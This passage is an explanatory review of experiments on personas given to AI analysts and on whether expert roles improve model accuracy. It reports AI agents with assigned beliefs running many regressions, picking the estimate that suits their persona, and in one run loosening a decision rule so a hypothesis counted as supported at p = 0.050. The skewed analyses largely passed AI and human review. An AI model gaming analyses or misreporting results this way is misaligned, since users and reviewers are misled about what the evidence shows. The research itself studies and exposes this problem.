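Two agents' notes on the immigration data show how exploratory analysis can go wrong. Both agents fitted simple regressions across all countries and found a small negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent called the results "consistently negative", citing estimates of −0.0020 without controls and −0.0007 with controls for individual characteristics. It treated them as evidence for its view, although the controls had shrunk the estimate by about two-thirds.

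The pro-immigration agent wrote that its nearly identical result "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that countries with many immigrants may differ from others in ways that also affect attitudes to welfare. It therefore planned to add country fixed effects, which remove stable differences between countries by comparing each country only with itself over time.

That objection is a good one, and a careful statistician might well raise it, but only one of the two agents did. An agent that accepts welcome results and looks for flaws in unwelcome ones will keep searching only when the result is unwelcome, and every step will look reasonable. A step doesn't have to move the result in the direction the agent wants. Across the thousands of regressions in the study, adding country fixed effects made a negative conclusion somewhat more likely, but an agent with a hundred attempts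 can still get the result it wants if a few of them don't help.

The choice of immigration measure affected the results more. An analyst can use the stock, which is the share of residents born abroad, or the flow, which is how many people have recently arrived. A country with many long-settled immigrants and few new arrivals has a high stock but a low flow. Regressions that used stocks mostly gave negative results, while those that used flows were more likely to give positive ones. The odds that a regression used flows were about twice as high for the pro-immigration persona as for the anti-immigration one. More generally, the more a choice favoured positive results, the more the pro-immigration persona tended to make it.

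Even so, the two personas tried largely the same analyses. Miao and colleagues pooled the regressions run by both personas and a neutral one, and 4,392 of them passed review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one, so a pro-immigration agent had plenty of acceptable positive results to choose from.

In a separate check, Miao and colleagues required every agent to use the stock of immigrants and a combined score for welfare support. The personas still reported different effects, evidently because the agents could still choose the sample, the controls and the type of regression.

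### Skewed analyses that pass review

Miao and colleagues had an AI agent from a different company, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.4, check each reported analysis for any error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas. The gaps reported above come only from analyses that passed.

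People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. Three reviewers read each analysis, and in 31 cases (78%) at least two found no major error, though individual reviewers often disagreed. The AI reviewer's verdict matched the human majority on 28 of the 40, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing every analysis.

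Before the review that produced these pass rates, another AI agent had already checked the analyses and repaired faulty margins of error. The reviewers were then asked whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable approach, which is a fairly low bar. Peer reviewers of a published study can judge roughly this much, though, since they get a similar amount of detail.

The reviewers could not detect the skew because they saw only one of the 100 regressions. The agent chose to use flows instead of stocks, and chose a particular set of countries, after seeing the results. Neither choice is an error in itself, so to detect the problem a reviewer needs to know what else the agent tried, or what other analysts would have found, which is the idea behind the "m-value" that Miao and colleagues propose.

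In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the auditor did see the whole record. It excluded 53% and 57% of the runs by the two personas that sought confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% of the runs by the neutral persona and the two with an expectation. These exclusions narrowed the gap between the personas but did not close it, and more than four in ten runs under the heaviest pressure to confirm still passed.

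The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test. It excluded 18% of that model's runs, compared with 48% for the worst-performing model. Sonnet 4.5 may be a better analyst, but a model may also be too lenient with work that resembles its own. Miao and colleagues used a different company's model for their review to avoid this problem.

### How much can a stated belief do by itself?

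Bertran and colleagues found that a stated expectation mattered little, but Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief was enough to produce opposing conclusions. This disagreement is harder to ignore because the third experiment, by Alizadeh and colleagues, used the immigration question and still got results closer to those of Bertran and colleagues.

The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under every condition. In one condition, the prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed the agents' methods but hardly moved their estimates. Claude Code included more countries and dropped some of its more elaborate controls, while Codex kept roughly the same countries and used fixed effects more often. In an earlier draft of the paper, *AI Coding Agents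 Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, the number of runs in which the agent judged the hypothesis supported rose from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. Differences of that size could easily be chance, but with so few runs, a moderate effect could also have gone unnoticed.

One of Claude Code's runs, a rare case, suggests how a belief might affect the final decision about whether the results support a hypothesis. Without the belief, the agent's plan required four of six regressions to be significant, along with several supporting checks. With the belief, the plan required only one significant result for a combined score and four of the six estimates pointing in the right direction. The agent then declared the hypothesis supported at a p-value of exactly 0.050, the conventional limit. Under the original rule, it would have had to declare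 the hypothesis unsupported.

In another condition, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to choose whichever of several defensible analyses gave the result closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from two out of 20 to 18, although its estimates as a whole changed little. Codex's rose only from three to five. An explicit instruction can therefore affect one agent much more than another, and the full set of estimates may not show the effect.

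| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| Regressions per run | Up to the agent | 100, in ten rounds | Up to the agent |
| Comparison | Hypothesis plausible or implausible | Two opposing beliefs | One belief or none |
| Main outcome | Verdict and p-value | One chosen estimate | All estimates, and verdict |
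| Effect of a stated belief | Modest | Opposing conclusions | No clear change in results |
| Effect of an instruction to find support | Large | Not tested | Large for Claude, small for GPT-5.5 |

The length of the search is probably the most important difference. Miao and colleagues found almost no gap in round 1, so if they had stopped there, they might have concluded that beliefs hardly matter. Their agents had to fit 100 regressions, vary them in seven ways and then pick one. The agents in the other two experiments could stop when they thought they had an answer. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code fitted about 53 regressions per run and Codex about 18, but neither had to keep revising its approach in light of earlier results.

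The prompts differed too. Miao and colleagues describe their personas as having only a belief, but the immigration personas also had instructions to approach the analysis from their perspective and to trust their own judgement about which findings are most credible and important. Every round began with an instruction to recall that perspective. This goes well beyond mentioning an opinion once, and the advice to trust one's own judgement about findings comes close to advice on what to select, though none of the instructions specified a particular result.

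Whether a study detects a persona's effect also depends on what it measures and compares. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the estimates in a run, so their figures for the estimates would largely miss an agent that ran the same regressions but reported a different one. They also compared one belief with no belief. If two opposing beliefs shift the result by the same amount in opposite directions, the gap between them is twice as large as the shift from neutral, and easier to detect.

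The choice of model explains less than one might expect. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap on the immigration question when they replaced Claude Code with Codex and GPT-5.4. Alizadeh and colleagues used the newest models of all and saw little effect from a belief, so it isn't simply that newer models are more easily swayed. The freedom to choose what to estimate can't be the whole explanation either, because the gap remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity in advance, as Bertran and colleagues had done.

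The subject may still affect how much a persona can change the result. In the human red-card study, 26 of the 29 estimates were above 1.02, so an agent with a sceptical persona would have had to search hard for a negative effect. In the immigration data, by contrast, thousands of acceptable regressions give estimates on both sides of zero.

None of the three experiments varied the number of rounds, the reminders and the wording of the belief one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. For someone who assigns a persona to an AI analyst, the length of the search is the most practical concern. A sceptical department head persona may do little damage if it answers after one regression, but it has far more opportunity to find what it expects if it can choose from a hundred. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the whole search took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

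## Does an expert role make the analysis more accurate?

Most people who assign an expert role hope it will improve the answer, and it plausibly could. A language model has learned from surgeons' case reports as well as patients' forum posts. If a prompt tells it to answer as a surgeon, it may draw more on the case reports, and therefore on surgeons' knowledge, vocabulary and standards for a complete answer. Testing whether this makes the model more accurate requires tasks with a known correct answer. The company filings had no such answer, but exam questions do, and so do some medical cases where a panel of specialists has already decided what to do.

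### Early results

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of personas and reasoning, tested identities rather than expertise. It assigned four models 19 identities, such as a physically disabled person or a lifelong Republican, and tested them on questions from 24 datasets in mathematics, law, medicine and other subjects. ChatGPT-3.5 scored on average 33% lower in the role of a physically disabled person than in that of an able-bodied one. In the disabled role, 58% of its errors were refusals to answer, although its response to a direct question was that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

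The prompts encouraged some of this. One said that the answers "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which asks the model to guess what such a person can't do. GPT-4-Turbo did best of the four models, but its accuracy fell on at least one dataset for 42% of the personas.

Studies of expert roles have produced conflicting results. Kong and colleagues (2024) reported that role-play improved reasoning, while Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that 15 tested only OpenAI's models. Some of the papers included no test without a persona, so they could not show that the persona helped.

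### Roles that have nothing to do with the task

Irrelevant details can still lower accuracy in newer models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions with checkable answers, adding lines such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". The added lines had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of the question sets, depending on the model. The effects were mostly negative, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. These figures exaggerate the problem because they count only the worst of twelve names or six colours, but the average effect of an irrelevant detail was also negative.

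Personas can also lower agents' scores on some tasks. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) gave three models 23 identities, each defined by gender, race or origin, religion, or job. The models then played a card game, shopped online, did chores in a simulated household, ran computer commands and queried a database. In the card game, DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 without a persona and 45.0 as someone "from Africa". On the two technical tasks (commands and queries), scores mostly stayed within 2 to 5 points of the score without a persona.

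The card game only weakly supports Cao and colleagues' view that these results reflect human stereotypes. Qwen3-235B played worst as a white person, dropping from 61.7 to 37.9, whereas DeepSeek-V3 played better than its baseline in that role. In two of the three models, every racial or regional identity lowered the score. Each persona also came with a short opening exchange that the baseline lacked, so the extra conversation may have caused part of the drop. Some smaller changes may mean nothing. The household scores move in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 tasks, so a four-point gain would be two more completed chores.

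Giving a model a temperament does not seem to help either. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Shahrokhian and colleagues had six open models label 579 segments of online mathematics tutoring, for example as the tutor giving an instruction or encouraging a student. Two agents, each with a bold, empathetic or neutral persona, labelled a segment and discussed their differences. If they could not agree, a neutral third agent chose the label.

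Borchers and colleagues found that, over more than 77,000 coding decisions, mixing personas did not significantly change how often the final label matched the human coders' label. Mixing personas delayed agreement among the agents in four of the six models. A single neutral agent usually did as well as the multi-agent discussion or better. Of 432 comparisons between the two, 70 showed statistically reliable differences, and 65 of those favoured the single agent. The other five all involved one model and one label.

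However, the accuracy measure was so crude that a modest benefit from mixed personas could easily have gone unnoticed. Based on the frequencies that Borchers and colleagues report, the human coders applied each label to about 8% of segments on average, so a program that never applied any label would have matched them on about 92% of decisions. The best model matched them on 90%. The personas also claimed no expertise, so the study is evidence only about temperament.

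### Expert roles on questions with an answer key

On the 27 question sets in *Principled Personas*, expert roles mostly helped a little or made no difference. Depending on the model and the type of expert, accuracy held steady or improved on 78% to 100% of the sets. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of the sets and getting worse on none. The largest Gemma model, when it played a very specialised expert, got worse on 22% and improved on 11%.

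Simple roles such as "an expert in biology" had no significant effect on average. The reliable gains came from roles that another model had written for each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation or in "properties of the ceiling function" (which rounds numbers up). But such a role also hints at what the question is about, and part of the benefit may come from that hint. Even with the hint, each step towards a more specialised role added only 0.8 percentage points to accuracy.

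Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas made answers to factual questions less accurate. They tested six models, mostly small ones. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. Without a persona, one model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. When assigned the role of a mathematics expert, it claimed that nine outcomes total less than 3, but only a pair of ones does.

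The damage varied a lot between models. Mistral-7B lost only 1.4 points on the exam, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68.4% to 46.3% overall and from 77.3% to 21.8% in the social sciences. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so forgotten facts can't explain the social science score. The model may have answered in a form that the scoring program could not read, in which case some of the reported loss of knowledge is due to formatting.

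Hu and colleagues found that expert roles helped on other tasks. When another model graded open-ended answers from 1 to 10, expert roles raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for programming. In one test, a "safety monitor" role also raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with tone, format and refusals but harm the recall of facts. That fits some of their models, but Mistral-7B got lower grades with expert roles in all eight categories, including writing.

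A system called PRISM learns when to use a role, since a role's value depends on the task. It trains the model to imitate the answers it gave under a persona where those seemed better, and adds a switch that turns off the effect of this training for other requests. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, the switch left the effect on for only about 6% of exam questions but for around three-quarters of the safety tests. The overall score rose from 71.8 to 73.5 with no loss on the exam, whereas always using the matching expert gave 72.2.

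### The right role in the wrong clinic

A role can raise accuracy in one setting and lower it in another without adding any expertise. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical models whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or seek emergency care. They used records of 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 routine cases. Playing an emergency physician or nurse raised the models' accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency patients, but often lowered it by around 10 points on the routine cases.

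One would expect this if the role mainly made the models more likely to recommend emergency care. Suppose 90% of the patients in an emergency department need such care and 10% of those at a family doctor's do. A model that always answers "emergency" is right 90% of the time in the emergency department and 10% of the time at the family doctor's, without using any information about the patients. Someone who tested the role only in the emergency department would call it an improvement in skill, when it might be a skew that suits the patients there.

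Users also can't reliably choose the direction of the skew. Abdullahi and colleagues tested "bold" and "cautious" versions of the emergency physician persona. The cautious version recommended emergency care more often than the bold one in two models and less often in two others.

### Different words, much the same decision

Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, compared GPT-5 with a real tumour board, a meeting at which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. They gave the model 100 past cases of digestive cancer and had it recommend a treatment as a surgeon, as a medical oncologist (who treats cancer with drugs) and as a radiation oncologist. GPT-5 matched the board's decision in 84 cases as the surgeon, 84 as the medical oncologist and 78 as the radiation oncologist. When told to act as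 the whole board, it matched the decision in 83. None of these differences was statistically significant.

In *Consistent but Biased*, a study of simulated surgical meetings, specialist roles changed GPT-5's language much more reliably than its decisions (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026). Between 94% and 99% of the answers contained the terms and considerations of the assigned specialty, yet all three specialists recommended the same type of treatment in 72 of the 100 cases. The paper cites this as evidence that the roles change the model's language but not its decisions.

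Stifini and colleagues go slightly too far in reading the lack of significant differences as real convergence. By their own calculations, 14 of their 15 comparisons had at most a 41% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. In 28 cases at least one specialist disagreed with the others, and because each role answered each case only once, we can't tell how much of this was noise. The study also had no condition without a role, so it can't show whether a specialist role helped.

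It does show how little specialist language reveals about the quality of an answer. By the published counts, that language appeared in 238 of the 246 answers that matched the board (97%) and in 53 of the 54 that did not (98%). A reader can use those shares to update the odds that an answer is right:

odds after seeing the language = odds before × (share of right answers with it ÷ share of wrong answers with it)

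The last factor is 97 ÷ 98, or about 0.99, so the odds hardly change. The role put the vocabulary into nearly every answer, right or wrong. A human surgeon's fluency is some evidence of training, because few people without training can talk that way.

GPT-5 agreed with the board more often when it also recommended treatments from outside its assigned specialty (87.8% of answers) than when it kept to that specialty (75.5%). Some cases call for combined treatment, which may explain part of the gap, but in those cases a surgeon who considers only surgery will miss part of the treatment.

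### Why the expert answer looks better

When questions have no answer key, researchers often ask another model to grade the answers, and expert roles tend to score well on some measures. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers out of 5 without being told which ones used a role. With the best method of choosing a role, the grade for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy went from 4.05 to 4.01.

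The roles did best on requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, where they made the answers more cautious and more structured. They did worse on requests for an explanation, and in finance and law the model without a role scored higher on average. The terminology a role adds may be a nuisance to someone who wants to understand a loan agreement.

An example from Hu and colleagues shows the grading problem. They asked a model for an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a financial report. The email written without a role scored 7 out of 10. With a writing expert's role, the model added a subject line and a numbered list of points to comment on, and the email scored 9. The second email is better, but a tidy layout would not make the figures in a credit analysis correct. Hu and colleagues say that their science role added no new facts and that its structured format suited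 the grader's expectations.

Human experts may also be unable to tell from the answers which persona did better. Abdullahi and colleagues showed three clinicians pairs of answers from cases where three AI graders had all picked the same persona as better. The clinicians reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgments about the quality of the reasoning.

### Tests on models from 2026

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on recent models in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real requests in which users had assigned a role, made a second version of each without the role, and continued both as conversations with a simulated user. A model graded most aspects of the answers, while a program checked whether they obeyed simple instructions, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly eight sentences. The table shows how much the role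 changed each score, in percentage points of its scale.

| Model | Depth of expertise | Completeness of procedure | Correctness, as graded | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (largest) | +19.3 | +16.1 | +9.1 | −28.9 |

Three of these models gave deeper and more complete answers in a role, so a role may well help a user who wants every item on a checklist covered. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no such gain. All four became much worse at following exact instructions. This is the study's firmest result because it does not depend on anyone's judgement. The correctness grades are the weakest evidence because, when Ji and colleagues regraded a sample with other companies' models, the direction of the effect depended on the grader.

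In one pair of answers, about detecting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, adding "as a data scientist" raised the grade for depth from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The new answer included specific statistical methods and a warning that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. Those details might be very useful, but the grade for depth doesn't establish that they are correct.

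More detail also gives a model more opportunities to invent things. Ji and colleagues examined 321 answers in which the largest Qwen model, while in a role, made claims with no support in the conversation. These answers were 7.3% of its total. About a third of these claims were statistics, and about a quarter were names of people, institutions or the like. On average, assigning a role increased unsupported details slightly, and the increase disappeared once they accounted for the answers being longer, so a model without a role might invent just as much if asked for an equally long answer.

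Ji and colleagues did not check answers against a key, and the studies above that did used models released in 2025 or earlier. So none of these studies tests whether an expert role makes a 2026 model more accurate. The closest test is Miao and colleagues', which used shuffled immigration data. Opposing personas led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to opposing results, although the right answer was about zero. But those personas supplied a belief about immigration, which an expert role need not do.

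## Why does a short role description change a model's judgement?

A language model predicts each word from the text before it, so a role description changes which words are likely to come next, even though it adds no facts about the case. Why the output shifts in a particular direction is less clear, and at least three explanations fit the experiments on filings and datasets.

### From a role to a verdict

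At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Replacing "a careful financial analyst" with "a short seller" in the prompt changes these probabilities but not the model itself.

Training probably determines which way a role shifts the model's judgement. Short sellers, who bet against companies, write a lot about hidden debts and doubtful accounts, so a prompt about a short seller should make words on those subjects more likely. Later training taught the model to follow instructions, so an instruction such as "probe for accounting concerns" also has an effect. This explanation is an inference, because the filings study did not trace any shift in a score to particular training texts.

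Whatever the model writes then becomes part of its input, so a small early shift can grow. Suppose that a neutral analyst opens with a criticism of the company half the time, and a short seller 80% of the time. Suppose also that the verdict is negative in 80% of the answers that open with a criticism and in 30% of the others. The chance of a negative verdict is then:

neutral analyst: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%

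short seller: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%

In this invented example, the role affects only the opening sentence and still adds 15 percentage points. In a real prompt, it can influence every later sentence as well.

Experiments with misleading hints support the idea that a model's own earlier words influence its later answers. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The same suggested answer changed a model's final answer more often when it was placed in the model's own earlier turn than when it was attributed to an expert. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt with the earlier turn also asked the model to explain its reasoning, which may have read as a request to defend that answer.

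The shift had partly begun before the models wrote any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin could predict from a model's internal state before it started reasoning whether it would switch to the hinted answer. Given one run that switched and one that did not, their detector picked out the one that switched 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The written reasoning may therefore justify a conclusion that the prompt had already made likely.

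The presence of extra text may sometimes matter as much as its meaning. In a game described in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), a model without a persona kept choosing an option labelled "Defect" even when its payoff was lower. Every persona the researchers added reversed that choice. They did not test meaningless text of the same length, so the personas' content may have played no part in the reversal.

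### The size of a persona effect in log odds

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured these changes in probability directly. Each prompt described a person in a short statement, such as "You accept moderate risk", then presented a situation and asked for answer A or B. They changed one attribute at a time and compared the log odds of the two answers:

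log odds = ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B)

The log odds are 0 when both answers are equally likely, positive when A is more likely and negative when B is. The persona effect is the difference in log odds between two values of the attribute, for example high and low risk tolerance.

In the model OLMo-3, after it had learned from example answers, the typical effect was 1.72, which multiplies the odds by about 5.6. What this does to the probability depends on the starting point:

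| Probability of A before | Log odds before | Log odds after adding 1.72 | Probability of A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 50% | 0 | 1.72 | 85% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 3.11 | 96% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.66 | 99% |

An effect that moves an undecided answer by 35 percentage points moves a nearly settled one by only 4. This may partly explain why roles hardly changed the judgments of court opinions in Asaad and colleagues' small checks. Similarly, Mirtaheri and Belkin found that models followed hints least often on algebra and much more often on common-sense questions.

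Zhou and colleagues tested 57 attributes, including age, occupation and risk tolerance, on seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair was a model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. On average, persona effects were 0.76 to 4.96 times as large after this training as before, depending on the pair.

The training did not change all effects equally. In OLMo-3, learning from example answers strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but the effect of gender weakened on all three question types. Using a separate multiplier for each combination predicted OLMo-3's answers to new questions better than using a single multiplier. The improvement was reliable but small, reducing the typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds.

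These patterns mostly did not carry over to other models. Zhou and colleagues took the multipliers from one pair, adjusted their overall strength and applied them to another pair. In 40 of 42 attempts, the transferred multipliers predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new pair. A more flexible adjustment avoided the significant losses but brought no significant benefit.

The persona effects carried over somewhat better between models. Predicting one trained model's effects directly from another's typically accounted for 47% of their squared size. Predictions that started from the same model's effects before training accounted for 62% to 79%. Testing a different model is therefore informative, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model in use.

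Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful. In all six pairs tested, new measurements predicted the answers better than the old pattern did, even with its strength adjusted. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often had little effect on how useful the earlier measurements were. Someone who finds that a short seller prompt is nearly harmless would have to check again after rewriting it.

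A trait can also lose most of its influence in a long description. When Zhou and colleagues put a single trait into a full profile of a person, it had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own in models that had not yet had the later training. The profile's length or its other contents could explain the drop. This suggests that adding "you are cautious" to the description of an elaborate AI double of an executive may do much less than it would in a one-line prompt.

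These were short choices between A and B, and the attributes were mostly everyday characteristics without directions for analysing evidence. A model's first-token probabilities can also differ from what it concludes after writing a page of analysis.

### Personas inside the model

A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used these activations to map personas in three open models. They assigned the models 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They removed answers that did not express the role, then averaged the activations for the rest to get one list of numbers for each role.

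These lists differed mainly in whether the role was a fantastical character or resembled the model's usual helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues defined the "assistant axis" as the average list for the default assistant minus the average list for the roles. Moving the activations along this axis changed the models' behaviour. For example, Qwen in the role of an economist normally named the company that developed it when asked where it came from. With its activations pushed away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

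Analytical roles lie close to the default assistant. "Analyst" and "consultant" were each among the five roles nearest the assistant end of the axis in two of the three models. But a role's distance from the assistant does not measure how much it skews judgement. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon role led to more harmful answers. A short seller and a long-only investor could likewise be similarly far from the assistant and still interpret a tax dispute in opposite ways. Lu and colleagues did not ask the models to weigh evidence, and they tested no models in reasoning mode.

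Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced a persona's influence through the layers of very small models. They used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "good student" and "bad student", and copied activations from one run into the other. Early layers turned the persona word into a richer representation, and middle layers used it to change the answer. This is causal evidence of how a persona affects the answer, but the effect was tiny. The probability the models gave to the correct answer was only about 0.3 percentage points lower with negative student personas than with positive ones.

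It is less clear whether a role changes what the model represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models historical roles such as Charles Darwin. They trained a simple program, a truth probe, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. In the Darwin role, a model might assert that light travels through an invisible "aether", as people of his time believed. The probe still placed such claims close to other false statements, only slightly nearer to true.

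The models did not defend these beliefs very firmly either. Sturgeon and colleagues put a false belief from the period into the model's reply, then asked the model whether it was sure, adding that many experts disagreed. Even Llama models trained further on 300 answers in character stood by the false belief only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements from the period.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger changes. As a model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, its internal representation of which answers were factual flipped back and forth. Its representation of general scientific facts stayed mostly stable. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model appeared to have taken part.

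The two results may be compatible. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts described a character, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' conversations contained earlier statements by the model on the disputed subject. If those statements caused the flips, a long analysis in role might change the model's internal representation more than the role description alone. But a probe may track what is plausible in the conversation instead of what is true, and neither study tested analyst personas reading a report. It is therefore unknown whether a model playing a short seller still represents the neutral reading internally.

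### Three explanations of the skew

One explanation is that the model follows an implied instruction. A prompt to act as a short seller and look for hidden liabilities is in effect a request for a gloomy reading, even if another line calls for neutrality. This fits the largest shifts in the filings study and Bertran and colleagues' finding that an instruction to seek confirmation mattered far more than an expectation.

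Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, also provide evidence for obedience as an explanation, although they interpret their results differently. They had two models summarise 200 Swiss court rulings in various legal roles. Another model rated one model's summaries for bias from 0 to 10, by looking for legal points in a neutral summary that they left out. Summaries written in the role of a judge averaged 6.5, while those for prosecutors averaged 0.15 points more and those for defence lawyers 0.48 more. But the prompt told defence lawyers to present arguments for their client and prosecutors to consider evidence on both sides, so the models may have been following those instructions.

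The skew also seems to have come more from how the facts were presented than from which facts were chosen. Legally trained readers judged all the defence summaries they saw from OpenAI's o1 to be favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Yet by the automated count, the facts in summaries written without a role were slightly more favourable to the defendant than those in summaries written in the defence lawyer role.

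Another explanation is that the model imitates a stereotype of the role. Gupta and colleagues found that the physically disabled persona lowered scores on 96% of their datasets, even though a physical disability doesn't make someone worse at mathematics. The historical roles also introduced beliefs associated with their period. The imitation may be inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues found that models correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in US surveys only 57% to 70% of the time, whereas two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. In the filings study, the retail investor role supplied only an identity and hardly moved the score, so stereotypes alone seem unlikely to explain the largest shifts there.

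The remaining explanation is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. Miao and colleagues' immigration agents behaved somewhat like this when one accepted a welcome result and the other questioned a nearly identical unwelcome one. The agents could then protect their stated beliefs through the further regressions they explored and the final estimate they selected.

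Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts that produce motivated reasoning in people also work on models, in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They repeated four political studies with ten models and no personas. In one of the original studies, people who expected to justify their party allegiance moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. No model's average answers correlated strongly with the human averages in any of the four studies. The researchers also gave some of the models demographic personas in one study, but this did not produce the human pattern either.

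This makes it less likely that models have a general human-like tendency to protect a group's position. It is weaker evidence about Miao and colleagues' agents, which received an explicit belief, repeated reminders of it and a hundred attempts. Many models also declined to answer, and only three gave enough answers in all four studies for a fair comparison.

The explanations make different predictions, so experiments could separate them:

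| Experiment | Implied instruction | Stereotype | Protected belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the title "short seller" but remove the directions | Skew mostly disappears | Skew remains | Skew disappears, as the prompt states no belief |
| Keep the directions but change the title to "analyst" | Skew remains | Skew shrinks | No clear prediction |
| State an invented belief, ask for an impartial review, and reverse a study's result without changing its method | Equal criticism of both versions | Equal criticism, as no familiar group holds the belief | More criticism of the unwelcome version |

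The last experiment is the most useful test of motivated reasoning because the quality of the evidence stays the same. If a model criticizes a small sample only when the result contradicts its assigned belief, neither the instruction nor a group stereotype explains the difference well. The model might still be imitating how people in general defend their opinions, without having any motive of its own, but this would be the same problem for someone relying on the analysis.

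None of these studies ran all three experiments. Implied instructions are currently the best-supported explanation for the large shifts in the filings study, while Miao and colleagues' results are the main reason to take belief protection seriously. A first check could be to count, in their agents' notes, how often each persona raised the same objection to welcome and unwelcome results.

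## Are several personas on one model independent advisers?

Several personas on one model are usually not independent advisers. When they read the same document, they tend to make the same mistakes, so five of them may be little more useful than one, even when they disagree sharply. This is easiest to see when the personas answer separately, with no discussion or chair, and the user simply averages their answers.

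### How much error averaging can remove

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. How much cancels depends on r, the correlation of the advisers' errors over many cases. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. If n advisers are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, then:

variance of the average's error = variance of one adviser's error × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

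With independent advisers, r is 0 and the variance falls to one nth. Comparing the two cases gives the number of independent advisers who would do as well as the panel:

effective number of independent advisers = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five advisers with r = 0.8, this is 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2. With r = 0.2, it is 5 ÷ 1.8, or about 2.8.

| Correlation of errors | 3 advisers | 5 advisers | 20 advisers | Upper limit |
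|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
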